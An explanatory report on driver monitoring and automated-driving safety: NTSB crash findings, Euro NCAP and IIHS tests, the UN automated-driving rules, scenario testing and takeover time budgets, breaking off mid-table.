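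Earlier alerts had come 29 and 8 seconds before impact. From these, NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This may be a little high, because the glance that led to the first alert must have begun more than 30 seconds before the crash. Counting only the time that clearly falls within those 30 seconds gives about 10 seconds. That would still put him at the limit of a rule that caps total time looking away at 10 seconds in 30, unless a longer look at the road had reset the count.

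The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in motorway roadworks in Philadelphia. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 116 km/h where the limit was 72 km/h. It struck two stationary cars and killed their drivers. This time the module recorded 5 seconds of unbroken attention to the windscreen, but an image from 2 seconds before impact showed the driver holding part of a rectangular object, apparently at the top of the steering wheel.

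NTSB investigators tested whether the system could detect a driver looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel. They put another driver in the same posture in a similar Mach-E and had him look directly at the phone. The software consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera is on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see a phone above and behind it, and the driver's eyes point in nearly the same direction whether he is looking at the phone or the road.

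Both crashes had causes besides poor monitoring. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the Philadelphia driver, that cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and that the driver of the stationary Honda in San Antonio was also impaired. Above 105 km/h, Ford's cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving, and automatic emergency braking did not activate in either crash. Only the drivers' attention could still have prevented the collisions, and the monitoring could not reliably check it.

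NTSB recommended that Ford add up short distractions over a longer period, distinguish between drivers looking at the road and drivers looking at a phone in front of it, and time its alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short. It asked the federal regulator to require the same of all new Level 2 cars. Ford told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that it would seriously consider the recommendations and that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The two positions are compatible because NTSB is criticizing Ford's design, and the system worked as designed.

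### Whether warnings change behaviour

Attention reminders work in a narrow sense. The Tesla drivers whom Mueller and colleagues followed got quicker at responding to them, but also looked away more.

That study had no comparison group driving without reminders, so it can't show that reminders are useless. The drivers might have become even more distracted without them. The study does suggest that a count of answered warnings is a poor measure of attention, because a driver who responds promptly to nearly every reminder may be attentive or may just have got used to looking up when the car beeps.

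The San Antonio driver's last half minute before the crash fits the more worrying interpretation. An alert 8 seconds before the crash presumably made him look up, but within 3 seconds he was dividing his attention again and looking mostly at the screen. We can't tell from one crash how often this happens. Warnings may well have kept many other drivers from crashing, and nobody investigates trips that end safely.

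Drivers' beliefs may contribute to their inattention. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things with the system on than when driving manually, and that they thought it was safer to do so. A chime warns these drivers to look back at the road, but it doesn't explain why looking away is dangerous, and the car's smooth driving seems to show that it isn't.

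Lockouts do penalise drivers for ignoring warnings, but drivers rarely reach them. In the Tesla study, only about 1 reminder in 240 ended in a lockout. A driver who glances up every few seconds may never get past the first alert, so a harsher final step would make no difference to her. Keeping a cumulative count of warnings and penalising drivers who get them often would address this behaviour better.

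### How Euro NCAP and IIHS test monitoring

Euro NCAP has made driver monitoring a much larger part of its ratings. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth 2 points until this year, and that 25 points are now available. The July 2026 version of the protocol defines several driver states that a car can earn points for detecting.

| State | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
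| Short distraction | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Drowsiness | Above 7 on a standard sleepiness scale, or an equivalent measure |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | No look at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for 6 seconds or more |

Detecting phone use and impairment from alcohol or drugs also earns points. The car must also respond to what it detects. If the driver is unresponsive, it must slow to a safe stop or below 10 km/h while staying in its lane and keeping its distance from vehicles ahead. It must begin this intervention within 5 seconds of the start of the distinct warning phase.

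Monitoring has to be on at the start of every journey, and drivers must not be able to adjust its sensitivity or switch it off with a single quick press. It has to work for drivers from their late teens to 80, for all skin tones, and in light ranging from near darkness to bright sun. Carmakers supply most of the evidence in a dossier, and test laboratories check samples of it. Euro NCAP also drives each car on the road and may withhold points if a feature causes serious problems with driver acceptance (*Driver Monitoring Test Procedure*, 2026), which gives carmakers a reason to avoid constant warnings. Under a separate Euro NCAP grading scheme, *Assisted Driving*, a car that offers assisted driving must also score at least half marks for driver monitoring and for driving collaboration.

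These rules would have caught more than Ford's 5-second timer did, but they leave gaps. Once a driver has acknowledged the first distraction warning, the manufacturer may suppress further warnings for the rest of the journey, provided the car also adjusts its safety systems to the driver's state. The most advanced phone test includes a phone held high on either side of the wheel, or in view of the windscreen but off to one side, but it excludes the area straight ahead of the driver. A car could therefore pass and still miss a phone held in roughly the position that NTSB investigators tested.

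IIHS rates the safeguards on Level 2 systems in the United States. Its tests cover how accurately the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects that the driver is holding a phone-like object, and whether a weight on the wheel defeats the hands-on check. In its first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS gave 11 of 14 systems, including BlueCruise, its lowest grade and gave none its highest.

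The magazine Consumer Reports also rates Level 2 systems, and NTSB notes that it and IIHS have reached different verdicts on some of the same vehicles. Nobody has established how much weight each safeguard deserves, so raters can disagree, and a buyer shouldn't rely too heavily on one grade. The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring that could settle the disagreement. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

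### Tesla's recall and the Fairfield crash

Regulators have tried to fix weak monitoring in cars already on the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy, a software update, added more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver. In April 2024, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened a review of whether the update was adequate, after crashes in cars that had received it. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

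Adding more alerts is a reasonable fix when drivers miss the existing ones. It helps less when a driver has learned to respond to alerts without paying attention, and not at all when the monitoring system classifies an inattentive driver as attentive.

Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car with two officers inside on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. The California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes with flares and cones after an earlier fatal crash. The Tesla drove into the closure at freeway speed and seriously injured both officers, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that Full Self-Driving was on. In a statement reported in Police1's *Dashcam*, the Highway Patrol stressed that Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system that needs continuous supervision.

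Dashcam video confirms the collision and the closure. But investigators have not independently established that Full Self-Driving was active at impact, and the Highway Patrol hasn't released the car's model or software version, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) points out. The main evidence so far is the driver's account, and a driver who has just hit a police car may have reasons to blame the software. The authorities had not announced any charges when Sukheja reported on the crash in *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*.

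Even if the account is true, it doesn't explain how the monitoring failed. The car may not have detected that his eyes were closed. It may have detected this and sounded alarms that didn't wake him, or he may have fallen asleep only moments before the crash. The car's logs could help show which of these happened. Under Euro NCAP's thresholds, a driver whose eyes have been closed for 6 seconds is unresponsive, and the car has to start its emergency manoeuvre within about another 5 seconds. At 105 km/h, it would travel about 320 metres in those 11 seconds. A system that met this standard could have prevented the crash if he had been asleep for a minute, but perhaps not if he had been asleep for only 5 seconds.

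### Should warnings come sooner in difficult traffic?

After the car in front pulled out, the Volvo drivers had only about 3 seconds before they would reach the obstacle, and even the low-trust drivers took roughly a second of that to start steering. If one of them had glanced away just as the car in front moved, neither a 5-second nor a 3-second timer would have warned the driver in time.

Frequent cut-ins and sudden lane changes make it more likely that a hazard will appear while the driver is looking away, so drivers in such traffic have good reason to keep their glances short. But no practical warning timer is short enough to catch every risky glance. A timer that warns sooner would have to work by changing drivers' habits, and there is little evidence that warnings do this.

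Stricter timers would also annoy some careful drivers. Drivers merging in heavy traffic have to check their mirrors and look over their shoulders, and a system that counts only looking ahead as attention will classify these checks as distraction. Drivers who are warned while doing the right thing may stop taking the warnings seriously.

Euro NCAP awards no points for warning a driver who looks at a mirror or the instruments. It instead rewards cars whose collision warnings or emergency braking activate at least 200 milliseconds earlier when the driver looks away. At 120 km/h, 200 milliseconds gains less than 7 metres, but the adjustment makes no noise when nothing is wrong. In dense traffic, increasing the following distance while the driver looks away would probably help more than another audible warning.

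The case for tightening the cumulative count is stronger, since it targets a habit of looking away and doesn't penalise single mirror checks. A car could allow 10 seconds of distraction in a 30-second period on an empty motorway and 6 in roadworks. These numbers are illustrative, and road trials would have to compare fixed and traffic-dependent limits to find out whether drivers behave any better.

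BlueCruise kept the same alert thresholds in the Philadelphia roadworks, despite the narrower lanes, limited shoulders and lower speed limit. The NTSB recommended that Ford take traffic and road complexity into account when limiting speed, but it made no such recommendation about the timing of alerts.

Existing adaptation mostly limits where hands-free driving is available. BlueCruise allows it only on mapped, limited-access roads, and usually ends it where lanes close or become too narrow. The UN proposal would similarly confine it to roads without junctions or crossings. But the map doesn't change when a motorway suddenly fills with merging lorries, and the driver may be allowed to look away for as long as when the road was empty.

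## Operating limits: how they are declared, tested and detected

A map can restrict hands-free driving to suitable roads, but a system also depends on weather, light, lane markings and what other vehicles do. A Level 3 or Level 4 system has to detect for itself when conditions are no longer suitable, so its maker has to define which conditions are suitable precisely enough for software to check.

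### Writing the limits down

New UN rules on automated driving list what a maker has to describe. The list includes geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft.

A maker can define a system's operational design domain as a set of attributes with permitted values. For a motorway system, these might be road type (motorway only), speed (0 to 130 km/h), rain (none to moderate) and lane lines (visible on at least one side). The car is inside its domain only while every attribute has a permitted value. The permitted values can also depend on each other. For example, the top speed might be 130 km/h on a dry road but 80 km/h in rain.

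Some attributes are hard to define. A maker can specify heavy rain in millimetres per hour, but spray from lorries may blind a camera more than the rain itself does. The UN's working group has put off agreeing a common vocabulary for describing such attributes, according to its list of future work on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Until it has one, two makers may describe the same motorway differently, and an authority will struggle to compare their descriptions.

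Under UN Regulation 171, a system above Level 2 must by definition manage every situation that can reasonably be expected within its domain without further input from the driver. Makers therefore have good reason to declare a small domain.

### How the car checks them

Location and speed are the easier limits to detect. The car finds its position by satellite, matches it to a map and looks up whether the system may operate there. The map also shows how far away the next exit is. The map can be out of date, and it won't show cones that a road crew put out this morning.

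Weather and light are harder to detect because the usual sensors measure them only indirectly. A rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much of it the drops scatter. This gives the amount of water on the glass, but not how far the camera can see. A light sensor detects darkness, but low sun can blind a camera while the sensor registers only a bright day.

The car can also check its own sensors for a blocked lens, a loose mounting or a lost signal, and compare them with each other. If the radar detects a vehicle ahead and the camera doesn't, something is probably wrong with one of them. A car with only cameras can't do much of this cross-checking.

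Perception software usually attaches a confidence score to each object it detects, and falling scores can indicate poor visibility. But the software gives no score to an object it hasn't detected, so a road hidden by glare may look much like an empty one. A better check is how far away the car can still recognise things that ought to be there, such as lane lines or signs recorded on its map.

How far it needs to see depends on its speed. To stop before a stationary obstacle, it needs at least this distance:

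d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 127 metres to stop from 130 km/h and about 35 metres from 64 km/h. The same fog can therefore be outside the limits of a fast motorway system but within those of a system for traffic jams.

### How much warning a limit allows

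| Limit | Example | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | The map shows the end of the permitted motorway 2 km ahead, and the car is travelling at 100 km/h | 72 seconds |
| Builds up | Fog cuts the detection range from 200 metres by 5 metres every second, and the car is travelling at 130 km/h | About 15 seconds |
| Appears suddenly | The car first recognises cones across its lane 100 metres ahead, at 100 km/h | 3.6 seconds |

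These examples are illustrative, and each figure is the most time the car could have. In the fog example, the car's range falls below the 127 metres it needs after 15 seconds. If the car takes 10 seconds to detect that its range is shrinking, only 5 seconds are left for everything else, including any request to the person inside.

Glare can build up slowly as the sun sinks or appear suddenly when the car leaves a tunnel. A lane closure can be known in advance if the road authority sends it to the car's map. Dense traffic shortens the warning because the vehicle in front may hide the cones until it swerves. For this reason, the Volvo drivers in the test-track experiments had only about 3 seconds of warning.

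Setting the car to react to the first sign of trouble would give more warning but also more false alarms, and a system that disengages at every shadow or burst of spray is of little use.

### One Level 3 system, item by item

California allows Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system only under the conditions that World Journal reported, and ordinary driving breaks some of them daily.

| Condition | What breaks it | How often |
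|---|---|---|
| Freeways in four metropolitan areas and two interstate routes towards Nevada | Taking an exit or leaving the area | On every trip |
| Daytime | Sunset | Every day, and before 5 p.m. in Los Angeles in December |
| Good weather | Rain or fog | Rain falls on roughly one day in ten in Los Angeles, mostly in winter |
| Up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | Traffic that flows normally | Whenever the jam clears, perhaps several times in one trip |

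The speed limit matters most, since it restricts the feature to congestion. Suppose a commuter on an approved freeway spends 40% of her driving time there below 64 km/h, 70% in daylight and 90% in good weather. If these conditions were independent, all three would hold for 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 25% of that time. The real share is probably lower because rain slows traffic and winter rush hours are partly dark, so jams tend to coincide with bad weather or darkness.

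That 25% could also be split into stretches too short to be useful. When a queue speeds up past 64 km/h, the car has to hand control back to the driver or hold up the traffic behind it. This helps explain why customers didn't much care for the early Level 3 features.

The car can easily check three of the four conditions, and they are mostly easy to predict. Only the weather needs real judgement. The list omits lane closures and faded markings, the limits that an owner can't look up before setting off.

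### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both cover Level 3 and above.

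An automated driving system (ADS) has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft global regulation quoted by Sidley also states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical performance requirements. The rules mostly concern how a maker must show that its system meets the standard.

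First, the maker needs a safety management system, which is a set of processes for finding and controlling risks from development until after the cars are on the road. Company staff and outside auditors regularly audit it. An auditor might ask who decides whether a software update needs new fog tests, and what happens when engineers disagree.

The maker then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Each claim in it needs evidence. One claim might be that the car always detects when fog cuts its sensor range below its stopping distance. The maker could support this with simulations of many fog densities, track tests with artificial fog and recordings from real roads.

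These sources of evidence have different weaknesses. Simulation can repeat a situation thousands of times, but only with the physics and behaviour that engineers put into it. Track tests use real sensors and brakes, though usually with dummies and scripted traffic. Road tests include events nobody thought to script, but dangerous ones are rare. The draft requires makers to show that their simulations are credible, and authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

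After approval, the maker must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. A data recorder in each car helps establish what happened. This reporting matters especially for operating limits, because a missed limit may first become apparent on the road.

The co-chair of the drafting group told the Forum that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This suits variable traffic, since a maker could tune its system to pass any fixed list of tests. But it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement, and the maker chooses much of the evidence. In a September paper, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no provision for assessing them. Guidance on interpreting the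 rules may fill some gaps, but the Forum won't vote on it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### What the rules ask about varied traffic

The rules tie the evidence to the domain that the maker has declared, not to a traffic mix that every car must handle, so a car for city streets has to cope with much more than a car for motorway queues. An annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals at the same level of detail. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal from Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, to include animals in the definition of road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

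Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs adds that tests should cover a broad enough range of other road users' real behaviour in the places where the system will operate. In a city with many motorcycles, tests would include riders squeezing between lanes. The guidance encourages manufacturers to justify statistically how many test participants they use. It creates no new obligations, so its effect depends largely on how firmly each authority applies it.

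### Who has adopted them

Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the rules, according to UN News, but their support doesn't make the rules law in those places.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force anywhere and will not be before late January 2027. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties do so. UN News and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both predicted that entry into force would take about a month.

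*Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), outlines the further step that the global regulation needs in each country. Governments that accept the 1998 agreement behind the regulation start their own procedures for using all or part of the text, and a government that decides it can't has to explain why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. NHTSA has instead begun updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

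China seems to be moving faster. Its representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Digital Trends reports that China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027.

### Sampling traffic

Waiting for difficult situations to occur on the road would take too long, so manufacturers use scenario-based testing. Engineers start with a type of situation, such as another vehicle cutting in. They describe it with parameters, including both vehicles' speeds, the gap between them, the rain and the light, and give each parameter a range. They then choose one value for each parameter to produce a test they can run.

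The number of possible tests grows very quickly as parameters are added. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, versions of a single cut-in, and five more parameters raise that to about 30 billion. A computer might simulate all 10 million, but nobody could run even a small fraction of them on a track.

Testers therefore have to sample. They can draw values in the proportions that occur in real traffic, which gives an estimate of how often the system would fail, but most of these tests will be easy. They can instead concentrate on hard combinations, such as a short gap on a wet road at dusk, and find failures sooner. They then have to correct for testing these combinations too often. If they test wet cut-ins ten times as often as these occur, each failure in the wet should count as a tenth of a failure. A third method covers every pair of values at least once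 in a few dozen tests, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions together.

Even a long run of successful tests leaves some doubt about a system's failure rate. If a system passes n independent tests drawn from real traffic without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 10,000 cut-ins without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet ten cut-ins a day would average three failures a day.

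More computing power would lower that number, but it wouldn't make coverage complete. Speeds and gaps vary continuously, so there is always an untested value between two tested ones. Other drivers may also behave differently around an automated car than they did in the recordings. Most importantly, the 3/n rule applies only to situations in the catalogue, so it doesn't cover types of events that nobody thought of.

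In draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposes judging coverage by environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, and notes that none of these is enough alone. Another proposal would let assessors test inside the domain, at its edge or outside it. Tests at the edge and outside show whether a car detects its limits, since a car that drives perfectly in light fog may keep driving the same way in thick fog.

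This is harder to examine in the newer "end-to-end" systems some makers use, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. In a paper on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan points out that such systems cope flexibly with traffic, but that engineers have limited insight into their decisions and may struggle to reproduce a failure. If engineers can't tell whether a car failed to detect fog or detected it and kept driving, they largely have to guess which test to run next.

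Monitoring in service can catch some of what testing misses. The European Commission tested possible warning indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of ordinary drivers. When one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83% of the time. These results come from human driving, though, and neither measure would detect a car that smoothly does the wrong thing with plenty of space around it.

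### Reduced visibility and EA26002

In March 2026 NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in poor visibility. Even a driver who is watching the road can't easily tell what the cameras detect, and may not realise that glare has made the system unreliable.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and developed software to detect when the cameras were performing badly. NHTSA is investigating whether that software recognises glare, fog and dust, and whether it warns the driver in time. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

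The agency has counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started developing an update in June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

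Nine crashes are few for so many cars, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility. The true number may be higher, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA is also looking at six recent incidents that may be related. It hasn't concluded that the cars have a defect.

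In July the agency asked Tesla for figures that would settle much of this. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks which conditions FSD recognises and drives through, which make it hand over to the driver and which it can't recognise at all. It also asks how long each step takes, from when the obscurity comes into view to when FSD recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages. If recognition took 2 seconds, the alert another second and the driver's response 1.5 seconds, a car at 105 km/h would travel about 131 metres before the driver acted.

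Two of the requests concern Tesla's decision to rely on cameras. NHTSA wants the test records and messages behind "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already given it. The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded. NHTSA also wants details of "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that Tesla has said eliminates glare problems. Even if it does, it would probably help less in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

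### School buses, school zones, floods and emergency scenes

Driverless cars have also failed when their sensors may have been working well. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its robotaxis' software after some of the cars had driven past stopped school buses. Stopped school buses are common on American streets, so they fall inside the operational design domain of any city robotaxi. The cars had to recognise the buses' signals and wait. A check on weather, location and sensor health would have found nothing wrong, because the cars had not reached an operating limit.

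School zones raise a similar problem because the speed limit changes with the time of day. A map can store the lower limit, but the car also needs to know whether it applies now, which may depend on a flashing light or the school calendar. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition about roughly 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied links to three videos and alleges that the cars speed in active school zones. The agency has recorded no crashes and hasn't yet decided whether to investigate.

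Floods are closer to a true operating limit, and driverless cars have had trouble with them too. Cameras and lidar mostly register the water's surface, so deep water can look much like a shallow puddle. A car that reacts only once its wheels are in the water reacts too late. Flood warnings and a list of underpasses that flood in storms would help more than the car's own sensors, since the operator could close those roads to the whole fleet in advance.

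At an emergency scene, a car has to detect the obstruction and do what the people in charge want. Most of the crash evidence on detection comes from cars with drivers. In 2021, NHTSA began investigating Teslas on Autopilot after 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends. Autopilot differs from robotaxi software, so those crashes can't show how often a driverless car would make the same mistake.

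Following an officer's instructions may be the harder part for a driverless car. UK-proposed guidance on the UN rules, available on GlobalAutoRegs, gives examples such as pulling over, moving out of the way and avoiding a particular road. Officers may give these instructions through lights, sirens, recorded messages or written signs. The system needs a strategy for responding, but the manufacturer may rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car. A police officer who wants a robotaxi moved may therefore have to know whether that company's cars respond to signals, or whether she must call the operator or drive the car herself.

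## Takeover requests and time budgets

When a Level 3 car is reaching one of its limits, it has to hand the driving to the person in the seat, who may be reading, because it can't wait for an operator to respond. The time budget is the period between the takeover request and the point at which the system can no longer handle the situation.

### The handover, step by step

Suppose a fallback user is reading on her phone at 120 km/h when cones close the lane ahead.

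| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit detected | The software recognises that the lane ends | It recognises this late, or never |
| 2. Request | A chime sounds and a message appears | She takes the chime for something else |
| 3. Eyes to the road | She looks up | She looks down again to finish a sentence |
| 4. Hands and feet back | She puts the phone down, holds the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals | The phone is still in her hand |
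| 5. Understanding | She sees where the lane goes and that a van is alongside | She sees the cones but not the van |
| 6. First deliberate input | She brakes or steers | She steers towards the van |
| 7. Stable control | The car settles in the correct lane at a suitable speed | She overcorrects and swerves |

Takeover time runs from step 2 to step 6. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate when the steering-wheel angle exceeds 2 degrees or the brake pedal is pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) used this definition in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles.

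The thresholds are meant to exclude a hand landing on the wheel or a foot coming to rest on the pedal, but they are rough. A startled driver who jerks the wheel meets them at once, while a driver who looks up, checks the road and correctly decides to carry straight on doesn't meet them until her next correction. Other researchers stop timing when the driver's hands touch the wheel or the driver presses a button, and times measured in such different ways shouldn't be averaged together.

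Drivers usually get their hands back on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. Taking the wheel is a practised movement that takes about as long on an empty road as in a complicated situation. Understanding the situation takes several glances, and the number depends on the traffic. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) cites an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the layout of the traffic. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other vehicles' relative speeds. Driving may require less than that, since a driver can ignore most of the cars, but a second or two to take the wheel is still far shorter than the perhaps 10 or 20 seconds needed for the full picture.

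Evidence from real roads is consistent with this. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, cites a 2024 study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds after a handover to return to their normal pattern of watching the road ahead.

In a Department for Transport experiment, researchers put 97 people in driving simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. The simulated car drove itself for two to four minutes while participants read, played Tetris, ate or did nothing. It then issued a takeover request. After the request, participants looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely at the mirrors. Some did not adjust their speed to the new conditions within the 30 seconds allowed.

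Drivers can also take over quickly without fully stopping what they were doing, so takeover times alone can miss this problem. In a UCL study, only 12% of those playing Tetris on a hand-held phone fully stopped and put it away, compared with about 90% of those reading a magazine. Average takeover times were nearly the same, at 4.6 seconds for Tetris and 4.3 seconds for the magazine.

### How long people take

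A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the usual reference, pooled 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because each is a group average, individual times vary more. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had nothing in their hands and when the warning combined several signals. Age had no consistent effect.

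Drivers can be slow to take over when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton recorded times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for non-urgent handovers in 2017. In the Department for Transport's experiment, the fastest person, who was holding a cup of water, took over in 0.7 seconds, and the slowest, who had a magazine, took 24.4 seconds. A few people with nothing to put down still took as long as 15 seconds.

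Takeover times are right-skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but there is no comparable limit on how slow a person can be. Most people take about 2 or 3 seconds. A few take longer because they drop their phone, look for the cap of their pen or don't immediately recognize the alert.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe such data. Suppose the median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. The time within which a given share of drivers has responded is then:

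T = 2.5 × e^(0.5z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to that share, such as 2.33 for 99%.

| Share of takeovers completed | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 s | 83 m |
| 90% | 4.7 s | 158 m |
| 95% | 5.7 s | 190 m |
| 99% | 8.0 s | 267 m |
| 99.9% | 11.7 s | 391 m |

The mean takeover time here is 2.8 seconds, close to the figure from the meta-analysis, but about four in ten drivers would take longer than that, and one in a hundred would take longer than 8 seconds. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each issue one request a day and allow 8 seconds, ten takeovers a day would be late.

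The numbers are illustrative, and the last two rows are the least certain because they depend on the shape of the tail. An experiment with 100 drivers has only about one driver beyond the 99th percentile. Real times may not follow a smooth curve. For many activities, the Department for Transport found two or three separate peaks, perhaps because some people stop immediately while others tidy up first.

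### Choosing a budget

Liang and colleagues express the design rule as a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers the time needed after the driver's first input, such as to finish a lane change, and any error in the prediction. In a 2021 experiment that compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. In our illustration, a 4-second buffer gives the median driver a budget of 6.5 seconds, or 217 metres at 120 km/h. A driver at the 99th percentile would need 12 seconds, or 400 metres.

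Across ten studies, the review calculates an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, using the budgets each study recommended. I'd treat the 6-second average as a weak guide that is probably too low. Five of the ten studies tested only two budgets, such as 4 and 7 seconds, and recommended the longer, so they could not have shown that drivers needed more time, such as 12 seconds.

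Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good takeover. The review lists 38 indicators, from lane position to heart rate. Some researchers count a takeover as good if the time to collision never falls very low, but a driver can achieve that by braking hard, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind.

### Why a longer budget isn't always better

A takeover request can come too early. A driver who looks up and sees an ordinary road may conclude that the warning was false and go back to her phone. After a few such warnings, she may respond more slowly to all of them. Early requests also end automated drives sooner than necessary.

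Liang and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as an upside-down U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows, level off and then slowly decline. They offer the curve as a hypothesis for others to test, and there is little evidence for the decline. One team tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable. Another found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. In these experiments, safety mostly stops improving at longer budgets, while efficiency, comfort and perhaps trust decline.

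The harm probably depends on the warning's content. A message that the motorway exit is 2 kilometres away gives the driver a minute at 120 km/h and is easy to verify. An unexplained alarm a minute before a hazard is much more likely to look like a mistake. A car can give a calm notice first, then an urgent one if the driver doesn't respond.

Longer budgets also tend to lengthen takeover times. When Gold and colleagues raised the budget from 5 to 7 seconds in 2013, the mean takeover time rose from 2.1 to 2.9 seconds. Other teams have mostly found the same. Drivers use some of the time they are given, so a takeover time recorded under a generous budget overstates how long they would need in an emergency.

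### Can a car predict its driver?

An adaptive time budget would vary with the driver's state and the situation. A driver watching the road might get 6 seconds, and one doing a crossword might get 12. Liang and colleagues recommend this approach because any fixed budget will be too short for some people and too long for others. It works only if the car can predict an individual's takeover time before it issues the request.

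In *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) had 57 people take over nine times each in a simulator, with a time budget of 7 seconds. Traffic and the difficulty of a memory task varied between trials. After each takeover, participants rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt. The researchers used the difference between the two ratings as the measure of perceived spare capacity, then trained a machine-learning model on 479 takeovers.

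| What the model knew | Average error | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
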